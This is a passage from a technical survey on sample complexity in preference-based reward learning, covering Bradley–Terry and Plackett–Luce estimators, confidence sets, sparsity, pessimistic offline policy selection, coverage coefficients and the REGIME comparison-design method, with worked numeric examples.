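The slip in the lemma for trajectories (Lemma 5.1) is more serious. Its constant is 2 + e^(−2HLB), which always lies between 2 and 3, so large rewards would seem not to increase the number of labels needed. The proof has 2 + e^(−2HLB) + e^(2HLB). The proof must be right, because in the one-dimensional case a gap of 10 requires 2.2 million labels, and no constant below 3 could account for that many. The lemma also has d log(1/δ) where the proof has d + log(1/δ). For four features and δ = 0.05, that is 12 instead of 7.

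### κ or √κ

In the one-dimensional case the standard error is at most √(κ/n), but the bound above is of order κ/√n. The extra factor of √κ appears because the proof bounds noise and curvature separately. It assumes answers as noisy as coin flips, but a log-likelihood as flat as it would be if answers were nearly certain. No comparison has both properties, because the variance of an answer and its weight in the Hessian at θ* both equal σ′(⟨θ*, xᵢ⟩).

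Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the factor to √κ with a confidence set from *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024). The set contains every θ in the ball whose log-likelihood is within β² of the maximum. For comparisons of trajectories, once n is moderately large,

β² = log(1/δ) + d log(4eLBn/d).

The formula does not contain κ. The proof tracks the ratio of the likelihood of a parameter θ to the likelihood of θ*. Each new answer changes this ratio, but its expected value stays at 1, and so does the expected value of its average over the whole ball. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this average ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. Parameters very close to θ̂ fit the answers almost as well as θ̂ does, so if θ̂ fitted far better than θ*, the average would also be large. The term with d accounts for the small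 fraction of the ball that these nearby parameters occupy.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the constant κ again to enclose this set in an ellipsoid. A parameter at V-distance r from θ̂ has a log-likelihood at least r²/(2κ) below the maximum, so r is at most √(2κ) β for any parameter in the set, apart from the λ term. Their proof omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the order of the bound.

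The confidence set of Lee and colleagues is also valid after all answers simultaneously, even if the agent chooses each pair based on earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues' proof treats the pairs as fixed, so it doesn't cover this adaptive choice. The stronger guarantee introduces the logarithm of n into β².

Lee and colleagues also give an ellipsoid that uses the Hessian at θ̂ instead of V. An extra factor in its radius grows with the square root of the largest allowed reward gap rather than exponentially. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep V because it takes less computation to update after each answer, and because the known regret bounds for the Hessian version still contain √κ.

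The cup example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the person divides the comparisons equally among the pairs A–C, B–C and A–B, and the estimated reward gaps for these pairs must have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. The bound B = 5 allows these gaps to be as large as 7.1, which makes κ about 1,180.

| Basis of the calculation | Comparisons needed, roughly |
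|---|---|
| Radius with κ, constants from Chen and colleagues | 2 billion |
| Radius with √κ, from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, with the 2 restored | 10 million |
| Hessian ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues, for an estimate near θ* | 500,000 |
| Ordinary large-sample standard errors | 4,000 |

The last row is an approximation, not a guarantee, but it is probably much closer to what an agent would get in practice. The theorems are a good guide to how the number of comparisons grows with the number of features and the accuracy, but their constants are unsuitable for planning a study.

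### Rankings of several trajectories

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to a person ranking K trajectories at once. The person picks each trajectory as the best with probability proportional to e^(reward), then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. If trajectories A, D and B have rewards 2, 1.8 and 1, the person ranks them in that order with probability 0.457 × 0.690 = 0.316.

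Zhu and colleagues analyse two estimators for such data. One maximises the exact Plackett–Luce likelihood. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate Bradley–Terry answers. For the ranking above, it multiplies three pairwise probabilities, 0.550 × 0.690 × 0.731 = 0.277. This is lower than the ranking's exact probability because treating the answers as independent gives some probability to cycles, such as A over D, D over B and B over A, which are impossible in a ranking. Each pair still follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so the split estimator also converges to θ*, but in large samples it is less precise than the exact one.

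The finite-sample bounds, however, give the exact estimator a larger radius than the split estimator, by an extra factor of K², which is 16 for four items and 81 for nine. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of the exact estimator is loose, and their simulation supports this. They drew features and weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items. The exact estimator had the smaller error in both cases, and its advantage was greater with nine items. But the simulation favours the exact estimator because the simulated rankings followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, and human rankings may not.

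Neither bound improves as K grows. The guarantee for the average pair is no better with n rankings than with n single comparisons, although each ranking contains more information and takes a person longer to produce. Zhu and colleagues restrict their theory to small K because people can't hold many options in mind, and they cite a recommendation of at most seven.

### When only a few features matter

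The mean squared error on the compared pairs is of order d/n, and no estimator can improve on this if all d weights may matter. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that if at most k of the weights are nonzero, even if nobody knows which ones, the best achievable error falls to order k log(d/k)/n. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, k log(d/k) is about 46, so the agent needs about 22 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants. The paper treats the norm bounds as fixed, so those constants still include a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

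The estimator that reaches this rate fits a separate model to every set of k features and keeps the best one. Choosing five features out of 100 takes about 75 million fits. A practical alternative is to subtract a penalty β(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|) from the average log-likelihood. This ℓ₁ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, keeps the problem convex and doesn't require the agent to know k. The resulting estimator has squared error of order k log(d)/n if the compared pairs are varied enough to separate the effects of the relevant features from those of the others. Without that condition, Yao and colleagues prove only a bound of order √(k log(d)/n). At this slower rate, halving the error on a reward gap takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many.

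*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives very similar rates for sparse rewards in a comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. In the paper's example, the reward has few non-zero weights, but the parameter that DPO must fit also has a dense part. A sparse estimator therefore suits the separate reward model but not DPO.

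In simulations with 100 features, Yao and colleagues found that the ℓ₁ penalty beat plain maximum likelihood, especially with few comparisons and few non-zero weights. They also trained a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using two datasets of preferences between written responses. The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3% at every sample size. When they trained the whole network, so that the features changed too, the improvement was 0.9%.

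The language-model results are weaker evidence for sparsity than they look. The model has 2,048 features, and on one dataset the layer used about 92 of them after 800 comparisons and about 154 after 3,200. If people's preferences depended on a fixed short list of these features, that number should level off as comparisons are added, but it hadn't by 3,200. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 features, the data are also almost certainly separable, so plain maximum likelihood has no finite solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from keeping the weights small, which a penalty on ‖θ‖² would also do. Sparsity is more plausible for features a designer has chosen by hand, since each stands for something a person might or might not care about. Yao and colleagues measure only how well the estimated reward predicts preferences, and leave the quality of the resulting policy to future work.

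## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Often the agent must choose a policy from existing comparisons without requesting more, which is called the offline setting. The obvious greedy method is to compute the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and pick the policy with the highest estimated reward, ⟨θ̂, φ(π)⟩. However many labels there are, this can fail if the compared pairs give no information about θ along a direction that matters for choosing the policy, and pessimistic scoring guards against this failure.

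### From parameter error to policy error

Let ρ be the radius of the confidence ellipsoid around θ̂. The earlier bound on the error in comparing two policies, which is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is then ρ times the length of their feature difference in the V⁻¹ norm. The greedy policy π̂ has at least as high an estimated reward as the best policy π*. If it is actually worse, the estimated difference between the two must be wrong by at least the suboptimality, so

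J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ρ ‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖_{V⁻¹}.

This is still a weak guarantee, because nobody knows in advance which policy π̂ will be. That policy is also likely to be one the data cover poorly, since the policies with the least data are the most likely to look much better than they are. A guarantee for the greedy policy therefore needs data that cover every policy the agent might pick. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this all-policy coverage, and shows that a pessimistic agent needs only single-policy coverage, which means good data about the policy it is meant to match.

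For linear rewards, the coverage coefficient is

Λ = ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹},

where Σ = V/n is the covariance of the compared feature differences and v is a reference vector, such as the average features of the recorded trajectories. A small Λ means good coverage. Λ is infinite if φ(π*) − v has a component in a direction along which no compared pair differs. Collecting more of the same pairs doesn't change Λ, because Σ is an average.

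### Unlimited labels on one pair

If the agent with only A–B labels has an unlimited number of them, it can determine that θ₁ − θ₂ = 1. But the bound ‖θ‖ ≤ 5 still allows the sum s = θ₁ + θ₂ to be anything from −7 to 7. The true sum is 3.

All these parameters predict the answers equally well, so the maximum-likelihood estimate could be any of them. The estimated rewards are (s + 1)/2 for A, (s − 1)/2 for B, 0 for C and 0.6s for D. The greedy choice is C if s is below −1, A if s is between −1 and 5, and D if s is above 5. The earlier parameter (3.5, 2.5) has s = 6, so its greedy choice is D.

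A pessimistic agent considers the worst case over s, either for the reward itself or for the advantage over a reference, here B.

| Trajectory | True reward | Lowest possible reward | Lowest possible advantage over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| D | 1.8 | −4.2 | −0.2 |

Pessimism relative to B correctly picks A, but pessimism without a reference picks C, the worst of the four trajectories. C's features are all zero, so its reward is 0 whatever the weights are, while every other trajectory could have a negative reward. Scoring raw rewards is the same as using C as the reference, even though the person never compared C with anything.

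### The pessimistic algorithm

The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues follows the same idea when the data are finite.

1. Compute the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ over the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ B.
2. Form the confidence set of all θ in the ball with ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ ρ.
3. Choose a reference vector v, and give each policy the lowest value of ⟨θ, φ(π) − v⟩ over the confidence set.
4. Return the policy with the highest such score.

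If the ellipsoid lies inside the ball, the score in step 3 has a closed form:

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − ρ ‖φ(π) − v‖_{V⁻¹}.

The first term is the estimated advantage over the reference, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. If the ellipsoid extends outside the ball, the formula gives a lower score than step 3, but the guarantee below still holds.

For any single θ, subtracting v shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But it changes which θ is the worst case for each policy, so the choice of v can change the final decision. For v, Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) recommend the average feature vector over one side of the recorded pairs in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

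If the reference is itself a policy, its score is zero. Zhan and colleagues point out that the learned policy is then, with high probability, at least as good as the reference. Pessimism is safe in this sense, but it may not improve on the reference. If the agent above used D as its reference, D would score 0 and A would score −0.2, so the agent would stay with D.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with agents that can still collect data. Those agents usually raise uncertain estimates, because trying an uncertain option shows whether it is good. An offline agent can't try the option, so it lowers the estimate.

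Finding the policy with the highest pessimistic score can take a lot of computation. In a small problem with known transitions and features that add up over steps, the search is a convex problem because the score is concave in the frequencies with which the policy visits each state-action pair, and those frequencies satisfy linear constraints. For general rewards, Zhan and colleagues call the search computationally hard and suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty on rewards that fit the answers badly. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't apply directly to neural networks, but they see the penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its original policy as a rough substitute for pessimism.

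### How many comparisons are enough

Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 covers trajectories when the transitions are known, so that the agent can compute φ(π) exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²) · ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

Here λ is added to the average Σ, and v is a reference for the whole trajectory. (The paper subtracts a reference at each step, which comes to the same thing.)

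The proof splits the suboptimality into three parts. Write J′(π) = J(π) − ⟨θ*, v⟩ for the true advantage over the reference. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

The middle part is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score. The last part is at most zero because θ* is in the confidence set, so the lowest value over the set can't exceed the true value. This leaves the amount by which the agent underestimates the best policy, which is at most 2ρ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{V⁻¹}. This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the learned policy. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover the best policy poorly, the agent can still compete with the best policy they cover well.

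If the data cover the relevant direction, λ can be small enough to ignore. The number of comparisons that guarantees an ε-optimal policy is then of order

κ²(d + log(1/δ)) Λ² / ε²,

or κ²dΛ²/ε² for a fixed δ. Using the sharper confidence set of Lee and colleagues in step 2 would replace κ² with κ, up to a logarithm.

The reference can change Λ a lot. In the earlier case with 1,000 comparisons of A with B and 10 of D with C, Λ² is 1.01 if B is the reference and about 70 if there is none. An agent without a reference would therefore need about 70 times as many comparisons, in the same proportions, to get the same guarantee. If there are no comparisons along some direction in which φ(π*) − v has length ℓ, the bound never falls below a constant times Bℓ, whatever n and λ are.

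### A greedy policy that never improves

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the greedy policy can fail at every sample size. The agent in their example picks one of four actions.

| Action | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). No action has the third feature, which is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. The person makes n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃. Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, the agent learns the second weight well but learns about the first from only one answer.

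With probability 0.27, the person picks a₂ over a₃ in that one comparison, although a₂ is worse by 1. The estimate of the first weight is then almost always positive. This makes a₁ look better than a₄, so the agent picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Its expected loss is therefore at least about 0.27, however large n is. The theorem states a weaker lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1.

The pessimistic policy's loss falls like 1/√n. Relative to a₃, the best action a₄ has only the second feature, so Λ is close to 1. The penalties on a₁ and a₂ don't shrink as n grows, because there is still only one answer about the first feature. The person never saw a₄ in any comparison, but comparing a₁ with a₂ was enough because they differ in the same way as a₄ and a₃.

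Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with sample sizes n from 10 to 500, repeating each 100 times. The estimate θ̂ converged in the norm defined by the data, but the greedy policy's suboptimality did not shrink to zero. The pessimistic policy, which used the same θ̂, approached the best action. The simulation confirms the theorem, but because the example was designed to make the greedy policy fail, the results don't measure how often that policy fails in practice.

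Greedy choices are safer when the agent has to stay close to the policy that produced the data. A KL penalty keeps it close by subtracting from the reward a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports an earlier bound for a greedy learner of order ηe^η/n, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. This bound needs no separate coverage condition, because staying close to the old policy already ensures coverage, but it grows exponentially with η. The corresponding bound for a pessimistic learner has the square of a coverage coefficient in place of e^η.

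### No method can avoid the coverage term

Poor coverage hurts every method, including pessimism. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least of order dΛ², Zhu and colleagues prove that any learner has suboptimality of order at least

Λ √(d/n)

on some problem whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ.

The proof uses d/3 situations with three actions each. In each situation, either the first or the second action is best, by a small margin. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first action (2% when Λ = 10), and the rest are between the second and third. The learner therefore has too few answers about the first action to tell whether it is better than the second, and must guess separately in each situation.

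The lower bound matches the upper bound in d, n and Λ. It doesn't contain κ, because the problems used to prove it have small rewards, so it doesn't show how strongly the bound must depend on κ when rewards are large. Each of these problems has a single decision, which is the case H = 1 of the trajectory setting.

### Unknown transitions

If the agent doesn't know the transitions, it can't compute φ(π) for policies other than those that produced the data. Zhan and colleagues extend their pessimistic algorithm, FREEHAND, to this case. FREEHAND keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. The extended version also keeps, for each step h, every transition model that fits the recorded moves nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward, relative to the reference, over the reward functions and transition models it kept.

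For linear rewards with known transitions, FREEHAND has the same guarantee as Zhu and colleagues' algorithm up to logarithmic factors. Unknown transitions add a second term to the error, of order

H r_max C_P √(log(H N_P/δ)/n),

where r_max is the largest trajectory reward, C_P measures how well the data cover the state-action pairs that the target policy visits, and N_P measures the size of the class of transition models. The factor H r_max appears because a mistaken transition at any of the H steps can change the reward of the whole trajectory. The reward may depend on the whole trajectory, but the agent still needs to learn only the transitions of individual steps.

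Unlabeled recordings are enough to learn the transitions. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts them separately and reports that FREEHAND needs on the order of C_P² r_max² H²/ε² of them, times a logarithm. With H = 20, r_max = 2 and ε = 0.1, the factor r_max² H²/ε² alone is 160,000. Collecting that many runs is feasible in a simulator but would be a lot for a physical arm.

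### Why covering whole trajectories is demanding

For rewards that aren't linear in a few known features, Zhan and colleagues measure coverage by C_tr, the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data. The corresponding ratio for individual state-action pairs, C_st, can be far smaller. Suppose the target policy always takes the right action, while the recorded policy takes it half the time at each of 20 steps, independently. Then C_st is 2, but only one recorded trajectory in 2²⁰ gets every step right, so C_tr is about a million.

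Linear rewards can avoid this problem. Suppose half the labels compare A with C and half compare B with C. The data never include D, so the ratio for D is infinite. But with C as the reference, the coverage coefficient for D is 1.2, because D's two features also occur in A and B. If the person valued progress and smoothness equally, D would be the best of the four, and the agent could learn this without any labels on D.

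Without such features, Zhan and colleagues prove that a small C_st isn't enough to guarantee a good policy, even if the reward is a sum over steps. For some data, the suboptimality stays above a constant however many comparisons there are. Suppose, for example, that each run has two steps, and that half the recorded runs are fast then slow and the other half slow then fast. Each speed occurs half the time at each step, so C_st is 2. But from comparisons of these runs we can learn only whether it is better to be fast early or late, not whether two fast steps are better than two slow ones. The A–B comparisons left the sum of the weights unknown in the same way.

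Later papers show that this difficulty depends on how the data arise. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) assume that one policy produced all the runs and chose each action from the current state alone. If the state doesn't record the first speed, such a policy can't always follow fast with slow and slow with fast. If the state does record it, the data lack the state-action pair fast-after-fast, so C_st is infinite. Under this assumption, and with rewards that add up over steps, they prove that an accurate model of total reward on the recorded runs is also accurate for other policies. The squared error grows by a factor of order H³C_st at most, instead of C_tr. With H = 20 and C_st = 2, that is 16,000 instead of a million. They prove this first for runs labelled with their total reward, then extend the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

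*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) combines the same idea with pessimism, so that the data need to cover only the best policy. If both trajectories in each pair come from the same recorded policy and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons needed is of order H⁴C_st/ε², times constants that depend on the preference model. Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed, but total rewards can reach H, and for Bradley–Terry answers the curvature constant over that range is exponential in H, so long trajectories can still require many comparisons.

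A learner needs more runs partly because each run has only one label. Ren and Xie prove that when the label is the total reward as a number, a learner may need on the order of H⁴/ε² runs, even with good coverage and deterministic transitions. The known lower bound when the learner sees every step's reward is H³/ε². If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of labelled runs needed can grow like 2^H. Nearly all recorded runs are then labelled failures, which gives the learner little information about which step went wrong.

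Asking people to compare single actions also avoids the need to cover whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues analyse answers that depend on Q*, the expected reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. The agent estimates which action is best in each state and takes it, without pessimism. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits, and one of the two compared actions must range over all the alternatives. Differences in Q* between actions are often much smaller than differences in reward between trajectories, which makes κ smaller too. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε² if the best action always wins by a clear margin. But these questions are harder for people, because to judge one movement of the arm they have to imagine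 how well it would do from there if it behaved optimally.

### Accurate reward models that lead to poor policies

Researchers usually judge reward models by how well they predict held-out comparisons. With unlimited A–B labels, every value of s passes this test perfectly, including s = −7, for which the greedy policy picks C and loses 2. The test measures error only on the kind of pairs that people compared. For linear rewards, Λ converts this error into a bound on the pessimistic policy's loss.

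Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, drop the Bradley–Terry model and use the comparisons as linear constraints on the reward. They construct an example in which maximum likelihood fails and their method finds the best policy. However, their guarantee for learning from comparisons is for predicting preferences between unseen pairs of trajectories, and a guarantee for a policy would also require a coverage condition.

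Even on the right trajectories, accuracy can be misleading because some ranking mistakes hurt the policy more than others. In the example, the weights (2, −0.5) rank five of the six pairs correctly and reverse only B and C, so the greedy policy still picks A and loses nothing. The weights (3.5, 2.5) also rank five pairs correctly, but they reverse A and D, so the greedy policy picks D and loses 0.2.

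Experiments with language models show a similar problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models against different reward models and measured the results with a separate reward model treated as ground truth. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test set of comparisons, correlated negatively with the quality of the language model trained against it. Accuracy on prompts close to those used in training predicted quality much better. That fits the theory, although the reward models here were neural networks and the theorems assume fixed features.

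Training makes the mismatch worse, since the policy moves away from the responses that people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects for this with importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This makes better use of any relevant comparisons, but if there are none, as with the sum of the reward weights in the A–B example, the agent has to be pessimistic or ask new questions.

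## Choosing all comparisons before any is labelled

An agent that chooses its own comparisons can avoid the gaps in coverage that a fixed dataset may have. It can choose them all before the person answers any, because how much a comparison reveals depends mostly on features the agent already knows. Statisticians call this kind of planning experimental design.

### Which pairs reveal the most

For a pair with feature difference x, one answer adds σ′(⟨θ*, x⟩) xxᵀ to the information about θ*. This matrix is the negative of the pair's term in the Hessian. It doesn't depend on the answer, but it does depend on the unknown θ* through σ′. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that design methods built on this quantity often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

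The simplest remedy is to use the same σ′ for every pair, as if the person were always indifferent. According to *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019), the information matrix is then the same as if people stated the difference as a number, so the best design depends on the features alone. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) recommends the covariance Σ because the agent can likewise compute it without estimating any weights. This shortcut overestimates the information from lopsided comparisons. In the four-trajectory example, an answer about A and C carries 42% of the information that the shortcut assigns to it.

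The most informative pair to compare is often different from the pair whose reward gap the agent is estimating. Suppose the goal is to estimate the gap between A and D, the two best trajectories, with a standard error of 0.1.

| Comparisons | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| A–D only | 404 |
| Half A–B, half C–D | 300 |
| Two thirds A–B, one third B–C | 183 |

The last plan works because the reward gap between A and D equals 0.4 times the gap between A and B minus 0.2 times the gap between B and C. Any errors in the two measured gaps shrink by the same factors. The plan depends on the reward being linear. If it isn't, only the direct comparison is safe.

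### REGIME step by step

REGIME, the method in Zhan and colleagues' paper on reward-agnostic learning, plans comparisons from features for an agent that doesn't know the transitions.

1. Explore the environment without any reward, until the learned transition model is accurate under every policy.
2. Set V = λI. In each of N rounds, find the two policies whose predicted embeddings are furthest apart in the norm ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{V⁻¹}. Call their difference x, and add xxᵀ to V.
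3. Run the two policies of each chosen pair once, and record the N pairs of trajectories.
4. Ask the person for all N labels.
5. Compute the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ within the norm bounds.
6. Return the policy with the highest estimated reward in the learned model.

Step 2 uses only calculation, so it needs no runs or labels. Each round adds the pair whose reward gap would be most uncertain after labelling the pairs already chosen.

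In the example, let V start at the identity, and let each policy always produce its own fixed trajectory. The table shows the squared V⁻¹ norm of each difference.

| Round | A–B | C–D | A–C, B–C | A–D, B–D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.52 | A–B |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.19 | C–D |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.18 | A–B |

In round 1 the lengths are the ordinary ones, and the method picks A–B because it is the longest. Adding A–B to V reduces its squared length from 2 to 2/3. C–D is perpendicular to A–B, so its squared length stays at 0.72. That is now the largest by a small margin, so the method picks C–D in round 2. It picks A–B again in round 3 and continues to alternate between these two pairs, never comparing A with D.

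An even split is also optimal by two classical criteria. D-optimal designs maximise the determinant of Σ, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. G-optimal designs minimise the length of the longest difference in the Σ⁻¹ norm. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same solutions, and that the largest squared length is then d. Half A–B and half C–D gives squared lengths of 2 for both pairs and 1.89 for A–C. The earlier plan of equal shares for A–B, A–C and B–C is nearly as good, with a maximum squared length of 2.16.

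In the offline bound, the number of comparisons was of order κ²dΛ²/ε². With an optimal design and any available policy as the reference, Λ² is at most d, so the number becomes κ²d²/ε². Because the design covers every policy, the agent can also skip pessimism and act greedily, as REGIME does in step 6.

### The theorem and why it holds

With the stacked features that Zhan and colleagues use, there are Hd weights, and R and B are the bounds for a single step. Their Theorem 1 requires λ ≥ 4HR² and a transition model whose average error ε′ is at most ε/(6BR√(H⁵d log N)). If N is at least of order

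λκ²B²R²H⁴d² log(1/δ) / ε²,

up to constants and further logarithms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy is at most ε worse than the best policy in the class the agent considers. With the smallest allowed λ, the number of comparisons is of order κ²B²R⁴H⁵d²/ε².

As in the offline case, the suboptimality is at most the parameter error in the V norm times the length of φ(π*) − φ(π̂) in the V⁻¹ norm. The agent doesn't know either policy in advance, but this length is at most the maximum length of φ(π) − φ(π′) over all pairs of policies, measured in the V⁻¹ norm after the N rounds. It is therefore enough to show that this maximum shrinks.

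The proof follows the determinant of V. Adding a difference x multiplies the determinant by 1 + ‖x‖²_{V⁻¹}. In the example it grows from 1 to 3, then to 5.16 and 8.6. If every round found a difference above some fixed length, the determinant would grow exponentially. It can't, because the features are bounded and V has only Hd dimensions, so the determinant grows no faster than a power of N. More exactly, the squared lengths of the N chosen differences add up to at most 2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd)). The longest remaining difference never gets longer as V grows, so at the end its squared length is no more than the average,

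2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd)) / N.

The labels come from single trajectories, while V contains averages over policies. A concentration inequality from Pacchiano and colleagues relates the two, and using it adds a term to the parameter error.

### What the number means

With ten features, ten steps, R = B = 1, a maximum trajectory reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, λ is 40 and κ is 2 + e + e⁻¹, or about 5.1. The bound is then 40 × 26 × 10⁴ × 100 / 0.01, or about 10¹¹ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At four seconds per comparison, the person would need about 13,000 years. The paper's printed formula for κ has 2r_max in place of r_max, which would give a κ of 9.5 and a total of 3.6 × 10¹¹ comparisons.

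Much of this number comes from a shortcut in the proof. The squared parameter error is a sum of three terms, one for the noise in the answers, one for λ and one for the difference between trajectories and policy averages. The proof replaces the sum with a product, which makes the final formula shorter but far larger. Keeping the sum gives

Hd (κ²Hd + λHB² + H³dR²B²) / ε²,

which is about 130 million for the same values. Most of that comes from the third term, which assumes that single runs can differ from their policy's average by as much as the norm bounds allow.

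Like the earlier bounds, the theorem shows how the number of labels grows, but it can't be used to decide how many to collect. Doubling the number of features takes about four times as many labels, and the number of states has no effect. It also guarantees that the plan eventually covers every direction in which policies differ.

### Labels that don't depend on the number of states

REGIME's main advantage is that it separates the two budgets. Zhan and colleagues compare it with the method of Pacchiano and colleagues in a tabular environment with unknown transitions, leaving B, R and H out of the comparison.

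| | Pairs of runs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

The S²Ad term comes from learning the transitions. The method of Pacchiano and colleagues requires a label on every pair of runs, including those used mainly to learn how the environment behaves. For the desk with 10,000 configurations, six actions and four features, S²Ad is 2.4 billion. With κ = 5.1, κ²d² is about 400. By this count, REGIME needs about six million times fewer labels. These are upper bounds, so the real saving may be much smaller, but the reason for it is sound, since an agent can learn how coffee moves without a person's labels.

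The number of runs is still large. In the ten-step example, the theorem requires the transition model to have an average error of about three in a million, which is plausible only in a simulator.

Collecting the labels last also lets many people answer at the same time, without waiting while the agent trains. Because the choice of pairs doesn't depend on any reward, the same recordings work for anyone whose reward is linear in the same features. If two people disagree about how bad a spill is, they can label the same pairs, and the agent can fit separate weights to each person's labels.

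Choosing all comparisons in advance prevents the agent from using early labels to choose later comparisons. In the example, half the labels go to comparing C with D, even though the first few dozen would show that C is a poor choice. The bound also still contains the factor κ², which Zhan and colleagues reduce in a variant that compares single actions.

### Linear transitions

When there are too many states to learn a full transition model, the agent can use a version called REGIME-lin. It assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which both the rewards and the transitions are linear in the features. The probability of moving to state s′ is then ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ for some unknown vectors μ(s′).

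REGIME uses the transition model only to predict policy embeddings, and the linear version estimates these directly. The entry of φ(π) for feature j at step h is the expected reward of π if the reward were feature j at step h and zero at every other step. The agent can therefore estimate each of the Hd entries by ordinary policy evaluation with least squares, using the feature as an artificial reward. It first collects data by exploring with a reward for visiting state-action pairs whose features it has rarely seen.

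The number of labels has the same bound as before. The number of exploratory runs is of order

H⁹B²R⁴d⁵ log(𝒩/δ) / ε²,

where 𝒩 measures the size of the policy class. If the policies choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score, log 𝒩 is itself at least proportional to Hd, so the runs grow at least like d⁶. Neither budget depends on the number of states. Zhan and colleagues call this the first such guarantee for preference-based learning in linear Markov decision processes. But with ten features and ten steps, the formula gives 10¹⁶ runs even before the logarithm.

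The assumption is also much stronger than assuming linear rewards. With four features, every next-state distribution must be a combination of the same four functions of the next state. The cup's features describe what the person cares about, and the amount of coffee spilled is a poor predictor of where the gripper will be next. One-hot features always satisfy the assumption, but they make d equal to the number of state-action pairs, which removes the advantage.

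### The search for the best pair

In step 2, REGIME must find the two policies that are furthest apart, and the theorem doesn't count the computation this takes. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that the search is intractable even in a tabular problem with known transitions. Ordinary planning is easy because it maximises a linear function of how often the policy visits each state-action pair. REGIME instead maximises the distance between embeddings, which is a convex function of those frequencies. Convex functions are usually easy to minimise, but maximising one is NP-hard in general because there can be a separate local maximum at each corner of the feasible set. The corners are the deterministic policies, and the desk with 20 steps and six actions has 6^200,000 of them.

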